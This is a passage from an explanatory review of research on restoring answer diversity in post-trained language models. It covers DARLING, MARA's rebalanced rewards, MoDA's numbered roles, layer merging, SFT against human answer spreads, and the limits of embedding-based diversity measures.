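One example in the DARLING paper also suggests a drawback that the averages don't show. A user asks which shop to check first for a leather wallet, and wants one suggestion without the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but justified each choice at length despite the user's request.

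### Cancelling the head start of common answers

DARLING needs a classifier to decide which answers are different. GX-Chen and colleagues do without one by working backwards from the exact solution of the training objective. In that solution, two answers a and b are equally likely when

r(a) + β log π_ref(a) = r(b) + β log π_ref(b).

Their method, MARA, makes this true for every answer whose reward passes a threshold. It takes the good answer that the reference model finds most likely as an anchor, z, and gives each other good answer y the reward

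r(z) + β log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ).

Bad answers keep their original rewards. If the four favourite animals start with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 and are equally good, then at β = 0.05 the cat gets a bonus of 0.014, the horse 0.035 and the octopus 0.069. With these bonuses, the exact solution gives each animal 25% instead of its original share. MARA's bonus for rare answers works in the opposite direction to typicality bias, which rewards common ones.

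GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA made language models and models that design molecules more varied, with no loss of quality. The formula looks riskier for long texts. One good story can easily be e^100 times less probable than another, which would add five points to its reward at β = 0.05. A bonus that large would outweigh most differences in quality above the threshold, so the result would depend heavily on the reward model never scoring a bad story above it. MARA also evens out the probabilities of exact texts rather than ideas, so an idea that can be worded in more ways would still come up more often.

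### Numbered roles

With DARLING and MARA, a developer has to decide in advance how varied the model should be. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method that lets a user or developer switch variety on. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with a system prompt that gives it a different role number from 1 to 6 but no description of the role. Each answer earns a reward for quality and another for its distance from the nearest of the other five answers. It gets the second reward only if its quality score is above a threshold based on five answers from the original model to the same prompt. Leaving out the role number is meant to restore the model's standard behaviour.

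The title comes from a test in which 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue" contained 40 different shades, up from 18 with the original Qwen3 8B. On open-ended queries from Infinity-Chat, embedding distance rose from 0.13 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for DivPO and about 0.2 for DARLING. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%.

That accuracy figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from the standard setting without role numbers, so it doesn't measure the quality of the varied answers. In addition, more than four fifths of the gain came from two multiple-choice tests on which the original model had done badly. When the models reasoned before answering, average accuracy rose by only one point.

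On NoveltyBench, which scores answer quality as well as variety, the results were mixed. For Qwen3 8B without reasoning, quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47 and the embedding distance between answers rose from 0.22 to 0.47. With reasoning, distance rose from 0.26 to 0.80 but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On Infinity-Chat, the distance with reasoning was 0.91, which implies an average similarity of about 0.09, compared with the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found between answers to unrelated prompts. The two studies used different embedding models, but answers that dissimilar may not be answering the question.

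In the sample answers to a prompt for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The six roles gave *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Great Gatsby*. These six books are all different, but four of the titles contain "night", and some of the books are doubtful answers to the prompt.

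Training made the answers more varied than the role numbers alone did. MoDA's embedding distance was 77% higher than the untrained model's with the same numbers. Without the quality gate, a reward for diversity alone made the answers even more varied, but accuracy collapsed when the roles were on.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* proposes pretraining a model on documents paired with notes about their meaning, then trying to preserve the spread of those notes during post-training. The aim is for the model to learn to follow instructions without narrowing what it writes about.

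### Combining a tuned model with its base model

A developer who has both a base model and its tuned version can also mix them without further training. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) combined the tuned model's lower layers, which are nearest the input, with the base model's upper layers. They tested every possible split point in 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

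Merged models generally gave more varied answers when more of their layers came from the base model. Nearly all of them had a higher embedding distance than the tuned model on stories, dialogue, translation and summaries. In Llama 2, quality fell as variety rose, so choosing how to split the layers mostly meant balancing the two.

Sumita and colleagues then compared the whole range of splits with temperatures from 0 to 2. In most settings, merging gave better combinations of quality and variety than changing the temperature did, though it still traded one for the other.

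The experiment measured quality only for translation and summaries, because a story can be good without resembling a reference text. It therefore can't show whether merged models write stories that are both good and varied. The Qwen results are also hard to interpret. The tuned model did worse than its base model on both translation and summaries, probably because all the models received plain text instead of the chat format the tuned model was trained on.

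### Matching the spread of people's answers

Most of these methods try to increase variety but set no target for how much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses people's answers as the target. Its collision ratio is the chance that two of the model's answers match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people are, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices. In the favourite-animal example, with the untuned model in place of people, the ratio would be 0.49 / 0.30, or about 1.6.

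The method is ordinary SFT on many people's answers to the same questions. SFT reduces the KL divergence from the people's distribution p to the model's distribution q, and the paper proves that the two chances of a match can't differ by more than

√KL(p ‖ q).

If the divergence is 0.01 and two people give the same answer 30% of the time, two answers from the model must match between 20% and 40% of the time. This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the KL penalty in RLHF, which averages over the model's own answers and so rises little when the model drops a rare one. Because this divergence averages over people's answers, it becomes large when the model never gives an answer that some people give.

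The researchers tested four small chat models on three large surveys of people's backgrounds and opinions. Three of the models started with median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough human answers to learn from, all four models' ratios came close to 1. On programming problems, some of the models were initially more varied than people, and the same training made them less varied. SFT therefore moves a model towards the spread of its examples, whether that is wider or narrower than the model's own. This fits the finding that Olmo's SFT stages removed or restored variety depending on their data.

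Someone has to collect those examples, though, and a ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the model's answers match people's. A model would also have a ratio of exactly 1 if it named the horse as often as people name the dog, and vice versa.

### Sameness that the measures miss

A method that rewards one kind of variety may leave other kinds of sameness untouched. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, argues that researchers have judged methods for preserving variety by surface measures, such as word sequences and embeddings. The paper instead examines two features of stories, the emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls) and the type of opening. Variety in both still collapsed in models trained to stay diverse. The paper's preliminary explanation is that preference data contains unstated preferences for certain arcs and openings, which training exploits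 and amplifies.

A story about a lighthouse keeper and one about an astronaut have quite different embeddings, and a classifier would probably label them as different answers. Every method here that scores variety by embeddings or by a classifier would therefore give both stories full credit. But if both open with the weather and end with a reconciliation, a reader of many such stories will still find them alike.

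*Narrative Flattening* (2026) similarly criticizes research on the narrowing of fiction for measuring repeated words and embedding distances without specifying which properties of a story are worth preserving. Once someone names a property, a developer can reward it. DARLING's multiplicative reward would work just as well with a classifier for emotional arcs, but developers would need a separate measure for each kind of sameness they notice.

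The objection applies to some results more than others. The gains in mathematics from DARLING and from training on questions produced with Verbalized Sampling don't depend on a measure of variety. People also rated stories produced with Verbalized Sampling as modestly more varied.

### Personal questions and released models

None of these studies reports its main results separately for personal questions. NoveltyBench includes subjective requests, and some of Infinity-Chat's queries ask for personal advice, but the published averages combine them with other kinds of prompts. The surveys come closest, since they ask people about their own lives and views. In that work, though, the model learns to answer as a random member of the public, which is the opposite of how a chat model with a settled character would answer.

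DARLING might not do much to stop models from repeatedly answering "octopus" when asked to choose an animal. Li and colleagues note that when their trained models repeat a simple answer, such as an animal, they tend to vary the explanation. If the classifier counted a new reason as a new answer, the training would reward a model for choosing the octopus again with a different reason.

No developer appears to have reported training a released chat model with any of the methods in this section. Meta's researchers helped develop DivPO and DARLING, but they present both as experiments on copies of Llama. Anyone can use Verbalized Sampling without a developer's help by pasting its prompt into a chat.

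Numbered roles might suit personal questions best, because answers could vary between users while staying consistent for each user. A service could assign each user a random role and keep it fixed, so that one person's assistant always prefers octopuses and another's always prefers horses. The MoDA experiments compared the roles with each other but did not test whether a role's favourites stay the same across chats or when the question changes.
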